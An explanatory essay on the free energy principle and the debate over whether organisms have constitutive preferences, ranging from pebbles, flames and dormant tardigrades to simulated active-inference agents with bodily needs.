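Friston's mathematics applies to anything that lasts as a distinct thing, including things that last without doing much. In *Free-energy and the brain*, Friston and Stephan (2007) wrote that a plant differs from a stone because it stays away from equilibrium by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, while a stone is largely at equilibrium.

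That is a real difference, but surprisal doesn't reflect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pebble in a deep cave spends 99.9% of its time between 10 and 12 °C. With only two states, inside that range and outside it, the pebble's average surprisal is about 0.008 nats. For an animal that spends 90% of its time in its usual temperature range, the same calculation gives 0.325 nats. If a system's typical states are its preferred states, the pebble has a stronger preference about its temperature than the animal does.

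### The pebble challenge

Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) call this kind of problem the pebble challenge in *Between pebbles and organisms*. They ask whether the free energy principle can reveal anything specific about living things, but the problem also applies to preferences.

They show how to apply the principle to a pebble. Its minerals, with their lattice structure and hardness, are the internal states. The pressure and temperature at its surface are the sensory states, and the heat it gives back to its surroundings is an active state. Given this blanket, one can describe the pebble as if it were inferring the causes of what happens at its surface and gathering evidence for its own existence.

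Critics showed that the derivation requires more than a blanket, so a defender might reply that pebbles may not meet the other conditions. But *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023), which treats the principle as part of physics, explicitly includes stones, at least over a suitable timescale. It adds that nobody working within this framework can draw a conclusive line between living and non-living things.

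Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2024), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, present the principle as an approach to modelling objects that affect one another. If so, it is not a flaw that the principle applies to pebbles as well as rabbits, just as it is not a flaw in counting that we can count both. But then the principle alone can't show that a rabbit has preferences and a pebble has none.

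Van Es and Kirchhoff use an egg-and-spoon race to explain why limits on a system's internal states imply limits on what its surroundings do to it. The egg's states are the internal states, the spoon's are the sensory states, and the runner is part of the environment. The egg stays whole only while the pushes it receives through the spoon remain within narrow limits, and the runner, not the egg, keeps them there.

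A healthy animal keeps itself within a narrow range of states, but in the race it is the runner who keeps the egg within its range. Anyone who inferred preferences from the range alone would have to say that the egg prefers to stay in the spoon.

In the four-step argument about organisms, the egg satisfies the first two steps but not the third, which requires a system to act in ways that keep returning it to its characteristic states. Friston and Stephan's comparison of a bird with a snowflake relied on this condition. According to *“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior*, the ability to act on one's surroundings to avoid damaging changes defines biological systems under the principle. Since the mathematics now also covers stones, the requirement that a system act in this way has to come from somewhere else.

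### Processes that depend on one another

Van Es and Kirchhoff take their remedy from enactivism. A network of processes is *operationally closed* if every process in it helps to enable some other member and also depends on some other member to enable it. It is *precarious* if its processes would stop or decay without this support. A system with both properties is *autonomous*.

Their main example is a single cell. Its metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together and lets the cell control what enters and leaves. This exchange brings in the nutrients that both need. Enzymes break down and the cell needs other enzymes to replace them, so none of these processes would continue for long without the others. Nutrients outside the cell also enable the exchange, but these processes don't produce them, so they belong to the environment.

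Van Es and Kirchhoff consider a pebble on a beach. Flowing water moves the pebble, which knocks against stones and other hard materials and wears down. This wear doesn't help to keep the water flowing or the pebble moving, so the processes don't form a loop.

This comparison may seem unfair, because it uses internal processes for the cell and external ones for the pebble. Van Es and Kirchhoff reply that nothing inside a pebble could operate even partly independently of the external processes. But the processes they list only shape the pebble. The bonds between its atoms hold it together, and one could draw a loop of dependence among the atoms, since each helps keep its neighbours in place. A better reason to exclude the pebble is that it isn't precarious, since its bonds need no fuel or repair.

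Autonomy also gives preferences a different basis. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, discusses a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar matters to the bacterium because it sustains the processes that keep the bacterium going. That would be true even if the bacterium rarely found any. The same reasoning explains why food is good for an animal that has been hungry for most of its life, which the appeal to typical states couldn't explain.

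But a well-fed bacterium and one that is about to starve can be equally autonomous, since the processes in both are still running. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a condition, *adaptivity*. As *The Problem of Meaning* explains, an adaptive system that is heading towards the limits of what it can survive changes course before it reaches them. Even among the states it can survive, some can then be better for it than others.

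Van Es and Kirchhoff try to express autonomy in the terms of the free energy principle, and have partial success:

- **A network with its own boundary.** They represent this as a large Markov blanket around several smaller ones. A shingle beach has the same structure, however, because it is a collection of pebbles that each have a blanket.
- **Enabling.** The principle describes how two systems influence each other, but one process can enable another without receiving anything directly in return. Two systems can also influence each other by getting in each other's way.
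- **Precariousness.** A nonequilibrium steady state requires continual exchange with the environment, which fits the precariousness of the whole. Applied to the parts, though, their account implies that when one process stops, the others fall like dominoes. Real organisms can often lose a process and carry on.

They conclude that the principle can reproduce a limited version of autonomy. The idea of autonomy comes from enactivism and couldn't be derived from the principle. Bogotá, who defends combining the two approaches, likewise thinks that the principle can model living systems without defining life or mind.

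### Mere and adaptive active inference

Friston and several colleagues had already offered their own answer in *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), which describes a spider that senses the world through vibrations in its web. By acting on what it infers, the spider gains evidence that it is “a critter-eating creature”. This illustrates the constitutive claim, since the spider's pursuit of flies confirms what kind of thing it is.

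Kirchhoff and colleagues admit that their account also covers coupled pendulums like Huygens's clocks, since one can describe each as inferring what the other is doing. They call this *mere active inference*. Unlike a pendulum, a system capable of *adaptive active inference* can also change how it interacts with its environment, as a spider does when it rebuilds its web somewhere else.

*The Problem of Meaning* defines adaptive active inference more precisely, as choosing actions that minimise expected free energy, and says that the inference attributed to pendulums is “only a description”. This definition can't explain where preferences come from, because a system must have preferences before anyone can calculate its expected free energy.

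The original version requires only that a system can change its interaction with its environment. This avoids the circularity but seems to include some machines. A self-tuning industrial controller, for example, adjusts how strongly it responds to its surroundings, but it does so to meet a target that an engineer chose. Kirchhoff and colleagues have identified something that many organisms do and pendulums don't, but they have added it to the principle, which applies to both organisms and pendulums without that addition.

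### Planning

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, distinguish cognition from simpler kinds of adaptive behaviour. They think a cognitive creature can disengage from the present and consider what would happen if it acted differently. An animal that stops at a fork and compares the two routes would meet this standard, but a bacterium wouldn't meet it merely by adjusting its swimming as the sugar around it changes.

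Their standard is for cognition, and they don't require an organism to meet it to have preferences. They accept that an organism's typical states partly constitute its phenotype, and that even single-celled organisms "expect" these states in an abstract, nonconscious sense. Someone who required planning for preferences would have to conclude that a bacterium, like a pebble, has none.

Other writers use the same principle but draw the line elsewhere. Calvo and Friston (2017), in *Predicting green*, treat plants as engaging in active inference because plants actively sample their surroundings for useful information. *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?* counts both plants and microorganisms as cognitive. The principle doesn't settle this disagreement because it applies to systems with very different generative models, and one has to study a plant to find out whether it can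 compare possible futures.

Corcoran and colleagues also warn that a system can be described as minimising free energy without carrying out the computation. Similarly, a system may behave as if it had planned by comparing several futures without having done so.

A system's planning can also have no bearing on whether it continues to exist. A chess program compares possible futures, but it would still exist if it lost every game. A bacterium may not plan, but it dies if it stops taking in nutrients. So planning may explain how a creature pursues its preferences, but it doesn't make those preferences part of what the creature is.

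### Kinds of particle

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues classify things by how their states influence one another and by how much random disturbances affect them. They use "particle" for a system of any size that meets their definition of a thing.

| Distinction | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Inert or active | It has no active states | It has active states |
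| Dissipative or conservative | Random disturbances affect its motion | Random disturbances are negligible |
| Ordinary or strange | Its active states directly influence its internal states | Its active states influence its internal states only indirectly |

They argue that the first distinction rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. Nobody can observe a particle's internal states directly, so any evidence that it minimises free energy has to come from its active states, which an inert particle lacks. Their example of an inert particle is the interior of a black hole.

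But a pebble isn't clearly inert. Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest treating the molecules on its surface as sensory states, the layer just beneath as active states and the rest as internal states, much as Friston does with a cell.

In 2019 Friston had separated inert from active particles by their *information length*, which roughly measures how varied their states are. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that this is a difference of degree. Adding enough varied pebbles to a shingle beach could eventually make its states as varied as those of a bacterium.

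If the pebble counts as active, it probably counts as conservative too, since Friston and colleagues say this is arguably true of all large objects. They write that conservative particles look as if they act with a purpose and seek preferred sensations. They also say that one can interpret a system's most likely path as its preferred path. For a pebble on a steep slope, that path leads downhill. Aristotle thought that stones fall because they seek their natural place, and this interpretation would revive his explanation.

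The definition of a strange particle does exclude the pebble, at least when the pebble is divided into layers, because its inside directly touches its active layer. A strange particle's inside has no direct contact with its active states, so it has to infer its own actions from what it senses. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish. An observer sees the fish searching for food, but the fish's own model may represent the water as carrying it along and delivering food to its mouth. They link this organisation to planning and to a basic form of agency.

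This definition still doesn't require the particle's actions to keep it in existence. In one of the paper's simulations, an arm produces something like handwriting because the researchers gave it expectations about a sequence of movements. Nothing would happen to the arm if it stopped writing. If a particle is strange, the mathematics implies certain things about how it will appear to behave, but doesn't determine whether the particle's preferences are constitutive or stipulated.

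### Measuring activity-dependence

A more direct approach is to ask how much a system's survival depends on what it does. *Activity-dependence* is this reference's own measure of that, and isn't part of the free energy literature. For a given system and period, it is

D = P(persists | acting) − P(persists | activity stopped)

The second probability assumes that someone stops the system's activity but leaves its surroundings unchanged. A score near 1 means the system will almost certainly last if it acts and almost certainly won't if it doesn't. A score of 0 means its activity makes no difference.

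In the table below, the bacterium's activity is swimming, taking in nutrients and repairing itself. The candle flame's activity is melting and vaporising wax and drawing in air, the pendulum's is swinging, and the pebble's is giving off heat. The candle has enough wax for four hours. All the probabilities are invented.

| System | Persists for an hour if acting | Persists for an hour if stopped | D over an hour | D over a day |
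|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Candle flame | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pebble | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pebble scores 0 even though its surprisal is very low. The egg in the spoon also scores 0, because stopping anything the egg does would not change its chance of falling, which depends on the runner's activity.

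The measure also distinguishes systems that need the same conditions but differ in how they obtain them. The 2023 article *Schrödinger's What is Life?* describes Friston's imaginary snowflake with wings, which keeps away from conditions that would melt it. It might have an 80% chance of lasting an afternoon if it could fly and 10% if it couldn't, which would give it a score of 0.70. An ordinary snowflake, which needs equally cold air, scores 0.

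The measure also applies to single activities. A caged bird would score close to 0 for searching for food, because its keeper feeds it anyway, but close to 1 for breathing. Its dependence on its own activity therefore varies by need, so no single score describes the whole bird.

The scores also depend on the period. The flame scores higher than the bacterium over an hour but lower over a day, because the candle runs out of wax whatever the flame does. What counts as persisting affects the scores too. A pendulum is still a pendulum when it isn't moving, but a dance ends when the dancers stop. If a thing is defined as a certain activity, it scores high by definition. This may partly explain the flame's score, since it is hard to say what a flame is apart from the burning.

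Even with that allowance, the flame is a problem for anyone who wants to infer preferences from activity-dependence. Few people would say that a flame prefers anything, although its activity keeps it going. It also nearly meets van Es and Kirchhoff's definition of autonomy. Heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each of these processes would soon stop without the others. Van Es and Kirchhoff could answer that a flame doesn't make a boundary like a cell's membrane. Some biologists would add that it doesn't rebuild the wick that channels its fuel.

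Adaptivity gives a clearer contrast. A flame that runs short of wax shrinks but does nothing to bring in more. Some bacteria change direction more often when they swim into water with less sugar, which makes them more likely to end up where there is more sugar. One could test whether this response matters by comparing them with bacteria that change direction just as often but at random. Only the first group would be regulating its activity according to its needs.

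Preferences and activity-dependence can also differ in living things. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years while doing almost nothing. A spore may therefore score close to 0, even though the bacterium that grows from it will have to feed to stay alive. A Pacific salmon's score for spawning could be negative, because a salmon prevented from maturing and swimming upriver might live longer. Yet salmon pursue spawning as strongly as they pursue anything.

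## Organisms that change, and parts that decay, 2022 to 2026

A young Pacific salmon in a river takes in salt through its gills. Before it moves to the sea, its gills change to get rid of salt, and if it went too early it could die there. So the states a salmon can live in change during its life, as do the states it is usually in. Anyone who says that an organism's characteristic states define what it is has to decide which part of its life to take them from.

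The pebble challenge was that the free energy principle applies to too many things. Some critics make the more damaging complaint that it misdescribes organisms, the original subject of the claim about preferences.

### Which states define a caterpillar?

In 2022 the enactivists Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued that living things have histories of a kind that a system in a steady state cannot have. Such a system can move between states, but the probability of each state stays the same. When an animal grows, learns a skill or becomes immune to a disease, those probabilities change, and the rules for how it moves from one state to another often change too.

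Suppose an insect spends 20 days as a caterpillar eating leaves, 10 days as a pupa eating nothing, and 20 days as a butterfly drinking nectar. A single distribution for its whole life gives these activities probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Eating leaves and drinking nectar then have the same surprisal, 0.92 nats, at every age. But a butterfly has no jaws to chew leaves, so this distribution can't guide its behavior. Giving each stage its own distribution solves that problem. But if the caterpillar's distribution covers only what caterpillars do, becoming a pupa has a probability of zero, so a caterpillar that avoided surprise would never pupate.

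The same question arises, less dramatically, as children grow. A newborn's resting heart rate is about 130 beats a minute. A doctor would worry about that rate in an adult, and about a rate of 65 in a newborn.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer think that writers on the free energy principle look in the wrong place for what stays the same. They use the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's distinction between *structure* and *organisation*. A system's structure is its actual parts and the actual relations between them. Its organisation is the more abstract pattern of relations that makes it a system of a certain class. A living cell's organisation, for example, is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and keeps the cell distinct from its surroundings. Much of a caterpillar's body breaks down inside the pupa, so its structure changes greatly, but the insect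 goes on producing itself throughout.

On this view, keeping a steady temperature is a matter of structure and doesn't show that a system has a living organisation. A crystal, for example, forms by itself and keeps its shape, but it doesn't continually produce its own parts. An organism also can't regulate its organisation as it regulates its temperature, because a body can be slightly too cold, whereas the network through which a cell produces itself is either running or not.

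They also argue that a steady state is incompatible with adaptivity, the ability to change course before it is too late. An adaptive act changes how the organism would otherwise have moved through its possible states, so the equations that described it before no longer apply. But a thermostat that turns on a heater also changes how a room's temperature would have moved, and one larger set of equations can cover the room with the heater on and off. To rule out a steady state, they need changes that no larger set of equations covers. Learning to drive is one of their better examples, because people don't keep returning to being unable to drive.

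### Taking a longer view

The natural reply is to look for the steady state over a longer period. Andy Clark has suggested treating an organism's whole life cycle as a strategy for minimising free energy, and Ramstead and colleagues apply the free energy principle to species as well as individuals. A caterpillar becomes a pupa only once, but in a large population where generations overlap, the proportions of caterpillars, pupae and butterflies could stay constant for years.

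Nave considers this reply using the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which normally feeds on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, it activates genes for the enzymes that digest lactose. This would be surprising for a bacterium that had only ever used glucose, but it is routine for the species.

The reply works fairly well for changes that every generation repeats. It works better if the probabilities depend on age, so that a caterpillar expects to be eating leaves on day 10 and turning into a pupa on day 20. But if age is one of the variables, no individual ever returns to an earlier state. The argument about preferences was that an organism keeps returning to its characteristic states because of how it acts. Now only the species returns to them, and it isn't clear why a state typical of the species should count as one that an individual member prefers.

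Nave also objects that a defender can't choose whichever scale makes the principle true. She draws on the philosophers Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios, who pointed out that an individual might need far longer than its lifetime to match the proportions typical of its kind. This matters most for humans, who do so many things that a distribution covering all of them would barely help predict what a particular person will do next. The distribution also changes over time. When Nave's great-grandmother turned one, nobody could be several miles above the Atlantic, but by the time she was 90, people were flying across it every day.

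### Changes that nobody could list in advance

Some changes have no precedent even in the species. Bacteria exchange small rings of DNA called plasmids, and one hypothesis is that *E. coli* acquired one of its genes for using lactose from another organism. Nave argues that before this happened, no model of the bacterium or its species would have given digesting lactose a meaningful probability. If an organism is defined by its model, the bacterium that received the gene ceased to exist and a different one replaced it. Most people would say that the same bacterium had gained an ability.

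She compares this with a pendulum. A physicist can describe every state a pendulum could be in by its angle and speed, including the states it would enter if someone knocked it. If a laser in the laboratory next door vaporised it, the equations would no longer apply, but the pendulum would no longer exist. So an outside event can either move a pendulum within a known set of states or destroy it, whereas it can also give an organism something new to do without destroying it.

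Nave follows Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman in calling such changes *unprestatable*, meaning that nobody could have listed the possibilities beforehand. She means more than that they are random. A stray particle can randomly flip a switch in a computer chip, but an engineer can still work out what would happen, because the circuit's design fixes the possible consequences.

A physicist might answer that one could in principle list every arrangement of the atoms in a bacterium and its surroundings, and that this list wouldn't grow when a plasmid arrived. That seems right, but someone who defines the organism by its states needs to know which arrangements are living *E. coli*, and the list wouldn't show that. The physicist's answer does make it harder to tell whether unprestatability is a fact about organisms or about the terms biologists use to describe them. Nave takes it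 to be a fact about organisms.

A weaker form of the claim about preferences can survive this objection. A bacterium that gains the ability to use lactose depends less on glucose, but it still needs some source of energy. Perhaps its constitutive preferences are only for very general things, such as energy, water and an intact membrane, and what satisfies them can change. This is plausible, but to reach this view one has to know what keeps a bacterium alive, and recording which states it is usually in is not enough to show that.

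A defender could also give up the steady state and describe an organism by its most likely path through life. This works for a caterpillar, whose most likely path leads through the pupa to the butterfly, but a fatally ill animal's most likely path still leads to death.

Another option is a model that can revise itself. *What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) discusses how Friston and the neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris used this idea to explain the effects of psychedelic drugs. Large doses make brain activity more disordered, and Carhart-Harris and Friston acknowledged that the drugs seem to “temporarily breach the free energy principle”. They proposed that free energy still falls at a higher level, because a brain that relaxes its firmest expectations can choose a better model from several candidates or remove parts of its model that it doesn't need. They compared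 this to annealing, in which metal is heated so that its atoms can settle into a better arrangement as it cools.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil object that the free energy principle assumes a space of possibilities fixed in advance, whereas that space changes when an organism reorganises. A model that can revise its preferred outcomes also needs a criterion for which revisions are improvements. Lower free energy can't be enough, because a starving animal could lower its free energy by coming to expect hunger.

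### Parts that need replacing

Nave's other main argument would apply even to an organism that never learned or changed its habits. It starts from the fact that living bodies constantly replace their materials. Some cellular slime moulds replace their entire outer membrane in roughly 4 to 10 minutes. Proteins in mammalian cells that aren't dividing typically last about two days. A human body replaces around 0.2% of its cell mass daily.

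Friston had said that a candle flame, unlike a cell, can't have a Markov blanket, because its molecules are in constant flux. Nave finds the contrast odd, since a cell's molecules are in constant flux too. A molecule outside the cell now may soon pass through the membrane and take part in reactions inside. If the blanket consists of particular molecules, it will fall apart long before the organism does.

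A defender can reply that the pattern is what matters and the molecules are interchangeable, just as a car with new wheels is still the same car. Nave grants this but points out that a car only allows people to replace its parts, whereas an organism depends on replacing them. A cell's enzymes and membrane gradually break down, and the cell lasts only because it keeps renewing them.

Having unstable parts isn't enough. Uranium is unstable, but forces inside each atom determine how long it lasts, and its decay doesn't power anything that makes more uranium. Gathering energy by its own movements isn't enough either. A solar panel that turns to follow the sun does this, but it won't disintegrate after a cloudy month.

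According to Nave, organisms also have *constraint closure*. She takes the idea from Montévil and the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. Brain Inspired, a neuroscience podcast on which she discussed it, also lists Robert Rosen, Kauffman, Alicia Juarrero and Terrence Deacon among those who have developed versions of its central ideas.

A *constraint* directs a flow of matter or energy without being used up by it, at least over the period considered. A pipe directs water, and an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. Chollat-Namy and Montévil define closure as a circle in which each constraint directs a process that maintains another constraint. In a bacterium, part of the circle runs as follows.

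1. The membrane holds enzymes and nutrients close together. It also keeps charged particles on one side, and the cell obtains usable energy by letting them flow back through.
2. Enzymes use this energy to build new molecules.
3. Some of those molecules are fats that go into the membrane, which would otherwise deteriorate.
4. Others are new enzymes, which replace the ones that have broken down.

An enzyme stays fixed over the few seconds in which it directs a reaction, but over a few days it wears out and the cell has to make it again. A pipe also wears out eventually, but the water flowing through it doesn't make a new one.

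This is why Nave rejects the usual enactivist definition of autonomy, which van Es and Kirchhoff used to exclude the pebble. A candle flame nearly satisfies that definition, although it never replaces its wick. Evaporation, cloud formation and rainfall also depend on one another. A river cuts the channel that guides it, which brings it closer to constraint closure, but the channel remains when the river dries up.

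Constraint closure also helps with the caterpillar. Chollat-Namy and Montévil stress that a closed organisation can still change, since an organism can gain or lose constraints while the rest go on maintaining one another. On this account, the caterpillar and the butterfly are one organism because the self-maintaining activity never stops, whether or not they share a set of states.

### Britain's electricity control centre

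Nave tests the difference between organisms and machines on a machine that looks quite lifelike. National Grid's control centre near Reading monitors millions of sensors and helps to keep 5,000 miles of power lines at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises as people make their morning coffee, it can call on reserves such as the Dinorwig power station in Wales, which releases water stored high on a mountain. It also forecasts demand and the weather to act before a shortage develops.

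The centre needs electricity to do all this. If it failed to match supply to demand and caused a blackout, it would run on backup generators for a while and then stop, so it has to succeed at its task to keep doing it. The engineer Guy Walker has said that the centre is in some respects closer to an organism than to a machine.

But the centre's wires and chips would still be there after it stopped, and it could carry on as before once someone restored the power. A growing bacterium that loses its energy supply also stops working, but its enzymes and membrane then deteriorate, and eventually no supply of nutrients will revive it.

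A system has *operational dependence* on its activity if it must act successfully to keep acting, and *existential dependence* if it must act successfully to keep existing. The control centre has only operational dependence, while the bacterium has both. Nave thinks that only existential dependence gives a system a stake in what it does. The 400 kilovolts are the goal of the people who built and use the grid, and the control centre has nothing to lose. She doubts that a bacterium can care about anything, but it could lose its existence by failing, so it has something that it might in principle come to care about.

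Existential dependence doesn't guarantee constraint closure. If a refrigeration plant had walls made of ice, the building would collapse when the plant stopped, because the walls would melt. The building therefore depends on the plant's activity to exist, but when the plant's steel compressor wears out, someone else has to replace it. A theory based only on existential dependence would have to treat this building much as it treats the bacterium. A theory based on constraint closure can distinguish them, because the building maintains one of its parts while the bacterium maintains nearly all of them.

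Showing that an organism has needs also doesn't establish that it has preferences. Nave says that we aren't projecting our own interests onto a bacterium when we describe it as needing to rebuild itself. That seems right, because the bacterium would fall apart if it didn't, whether or not anyone was watching. But a tree needs iron whether or not it can get enough, and we can't infer from this whether the tree prefers anything. To have a preference, an organism probably has to do something about its need, which is what Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity was meant to add.

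### The reception of Nave's argument

According to Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025), some writers changed how they use the free energy principle as it became clear that it applies to any stable object. They stopped using it to explain why organisms in particular have purposes and started using it to argue that no kind of purpose is unique to organisms. Nave replies that this reasoning is backwards, because a theory that can't distinguish a bacterium from a pendulum may just leave out what distinguishes them.

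Someone can consistently deny that organisms have a distinctive kind of purpose, but then they can't claim that constitutive preferences set a mammal apart from a thermostat. They would have to say either that the thermostat has such preferences too, or that neither really does and "preference" is just a convenient way of talking.

Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. Colombo reviewed it for the BJPS Review of Books in November 2025 and called it “a welcome intervention in this debate”. Nave had used his criticisms of the principle in her thesis, and wrote that his papers had been pivotal in helping her to understand the principle, so the praise comes from an ally.

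Hohwy's version of the argument overlaps with Nave's. He restricts it to systems that organise and maintain themselves, and he could adopt constraint closure as an account of what that involves. Nave thinks that animals may well use layers of prediction to anticipate threats to their survival, but she objects to treating successful prediction as the goal because she thinks it is only a means. The two could agree about much of what happens in an animal's brain and still disagree about why the animal's preferred states are preferred. Hohwy would appeal to the states the animal tends to visit, while Nave would appeal to what keeps its body from falling apart.

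### Dormancy and life support

If an organism has to keep acting to exist, one that stops acting should cease to exist. Nave approvingly quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism “has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence”. Several living things seem to be counterexamples.

| Case | What has stopped | What preserves the body meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Dried tardigrade | Nearly all its chemistry | Dryness, and protective molecules it has made |
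| Bacterial spore | Nearly all its chemistry | A dry core and a tough coat made by the parent cell |
| Frozen embryo | Nearly all its chemistry | Liquid nitrogen supplied by a clinic |
| Patient on a ventilator | The muscular work of breathing | The patient's cells, using oxygen from the machine |

Tardigrades are animals about a millimetre long or less, and many live in moss. When the moss dries out, some species lose nearly all their water, curl up and stop moving. They can walk again within hours of getting wet. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported reviving tardigrades from Antarctic moss that had been frozen for about 30 years.

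During that time, the tardigrades were more like the control centre in a blackout than like an active bacterium. Their activity had almost stopped, but their structure remained, and they resumed activity when conditions improved. In 1959 the biologist David Keilin named this condition *cryptobiosis*, or hidden life. He suggested that for an organism in this state, being alive means having an intact structure. This is a problem for Jonas, and for anyone who thinks that only machines can stop and start again.

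A dried tardigrade that revives has the same body as before, so it doesn't seem accurate to say that it died and came back to life, or that it ceased to exist and a new animal replaced it. It would be better to say that organisms need to be active sooner or later. DNA damage builds up while an organism is dormant, and the organism has to repair it after reviving. If it stays dormant too long, there is too much to repair.

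But the control centre's chips will eventually decay too, possibly long after the tardigrade can no longer be revived. So the difference between them can't just be how long each lasts without acting. A better way to distinguish them is by who makes the repairs. A tardigrade made its own body and mends it when water returns after drying out, whereas engineers built the control centre and will have to mend it. This distinction keeps the idea of constraint closure but allows self-maintenance to pause.

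If the circle can pause, existential dependence no longer holds at every moment. A dried tardigrade needs water to start moving again but not to go on existing, and it may last longer dry. We might still say that it prefers moist conditions, as we say that someone fast asleep prefers tea to coffee, but this preference is about how to live once active, not about what keeps the animal in existence now.

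Frozen embryos show the difference more clearly. In 2025 a baby was born from an embryo that had been frozen for about 30 years. Suppose such an embryo had grown for five days at 37 °C before being frozen at −196 °C. After 30 years, it would have spent less than 0.05% of its existence at 37 °C, so being warm would have a surprisal of about 7.7 nats based on those frequencies. If its typical states were its preferred ones, it would prefer to stay frozen. Defining its preferred states as those that keep it in existence leads to the same problem, because liquid nitrogen preserves it very well. Only facts about what a human embryo can grow into make 37 °C the right temperature for it.

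The frozen embryo also depends on other people's activity, as the egg in the spoon depended on the runner. If the clinic stopped topping up the liquid nitrogen, the embryo would soon thaw and die. An embryo in the womb also relies on someone else to keep it warm and fed, but it uses what it receives to build its own body, which a frozen embryo does not do.

Life support is different again, because it usually replaces only some of what a body does. A ventilator moves air in and out of a patient's lungs, and a dialysis machine filters the blood when the kidneys have failed, but the patient's cells still make enzymes and membranes. Constraint closure is intact within her cells, but the loop of processes that sustains her whole body now includes a machine that she doesn't maintain.

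During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 20 °C and stop her circulation, often for up to half an hour. During that time, the electrical activity of her brain largely stops, and she does almost nothing to keep herself alive. The cold protects her mainly by reducing her need for oxygen.

The ventilated patient's breathing has an activity-dependence close to 0, because the machine supplies her with air whether or not she tries to breathe. But she needs oxygen as much as before, and if she is conscious she may want very much to go on living. So a low score for getting something doesn't show that a system has no stake in having it. Her stake depends on what the oxygen does in her cells, which use it to rebuild themselves and would begin to die within minutes without it.

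## Simulated agents with bodies to maintain, 2019 to 2026

Most simulated agents prefer the states a programmer chose for them, and their programs run equally well whether or not they reach those states. So they don't need anything in the way that the patient on a ventilator needs oxygen.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri trained agents to cross a nine-square grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. They set the preference distribution in advance, in four versions. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" ones spread it over several, and each kind came with or without intermediate goals. With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents reached the bottom right corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With only the final goal, usually at least six of the ten reached it, and the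 agents learned more about the grid.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function, and that goals don't emerge from minimising free energy alone. If they had set the top right corner as the preferred location, the agents would have headed there. An agent that missed its goal also lost nothing, since every episode lasted five steps regardless.

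In the notes to his 2020 paper, Hohwy suggests that if a designer has fixed everything a machine can do, the designer has done the active inference on its behalf. This fits a thermostat. The grid agents are harder to classify, because they compare courses of action by expected free energy, which is Hohwy's mark of a genuine self-organiser, but people supplied both their moves and their goal. Hohwy worries that such systems may only emulate a system with norms of its own, but allows that some might be truly normative "and therefore self-organising". His main argument runs in the opposite direction, from self-organisation to norms, so for machines he would need an independent test of one or the other.

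### Bodies that can fail

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves. They recommended soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors to register the damage, whereas engineers usually make robots last by making them tougher. The robot would regulate its own condition, and signals about that condition would play the part that feelings play in animals.

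Death for such a robot would be physical breakdown, which it could delay by withdrawing from whatever was harming it. Man and Damasio were proposing a class of machines, so they had no survival figures to report. Their idea has one clear advantage over a programmed goal, which is that engineers choose the material but can't change how much strain it will bear by editing a program. Vulnerability isn't enough, since the egg in the spoon is vulnerable too. Unlike the egg, the robot would respond to its injuries, but it would still lack constraint closure if engineers had to replace its worn parts.

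In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) simulated an agent with two needs, energy and company. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that falls by 0.03 at every step and has an initial target of 0.7. The agent can eat, play with a friend or explore. Eating adds 0.4 to energy if food is present, and playing adds 0.4 to company if a friend is present. The agent dies if energy reaches zero, but not if company does.

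Agents in the simplest version chose to play 87% of the time and eat 13%, and survived for 123 of the 300 steps on average. Khan and Lowe then added a simulated stress hormone, which rises when the agent's observations become more surprising or when no action stands out as best. The hormone raised the energy target to about 0.81 on average, and survival rose to 267 steps. Agents that could also learn how their actions changed their condition survived for 288 steps.

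The agent is programmed with a preference for not feeling hungry and a weaker one for not feeling lonely. The two preferences look much alike in the program, and only the rules of the simulated world make one of them necessary for survival.

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, simulated a more dangerous world. Their agent forages on a grid of 36 squares, with food on one and water on another, and can die of hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen. Food and water reserves have ten levels and drop by one at every step. Oxygen has six levels and drops by two for each step the agent spends in the water, so drinking relieves thirst at the risk of drowning. The agent gets unreliable readings of its needs and plans three steps ahead. An episode lasts 120 steps if the agent survives.

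The basic forager survived for 56% of an episode on average, or about 67 steps. Grimbly and colleagues tried two changes. The first made the reading for the most urgent need correct 90% of the time instead of 65%, but made the other two readings less reliable. Survival rose to 83%. The second made the preference for food or water grow as the agent judged itself hungrier or thirstier. Survival rose to 67%, but that gain could be due to chance because there were only eleven layouts of the grid. Agents with both changes survived for 94% of the episode. Both changes also helped on average across 72 further layouts.

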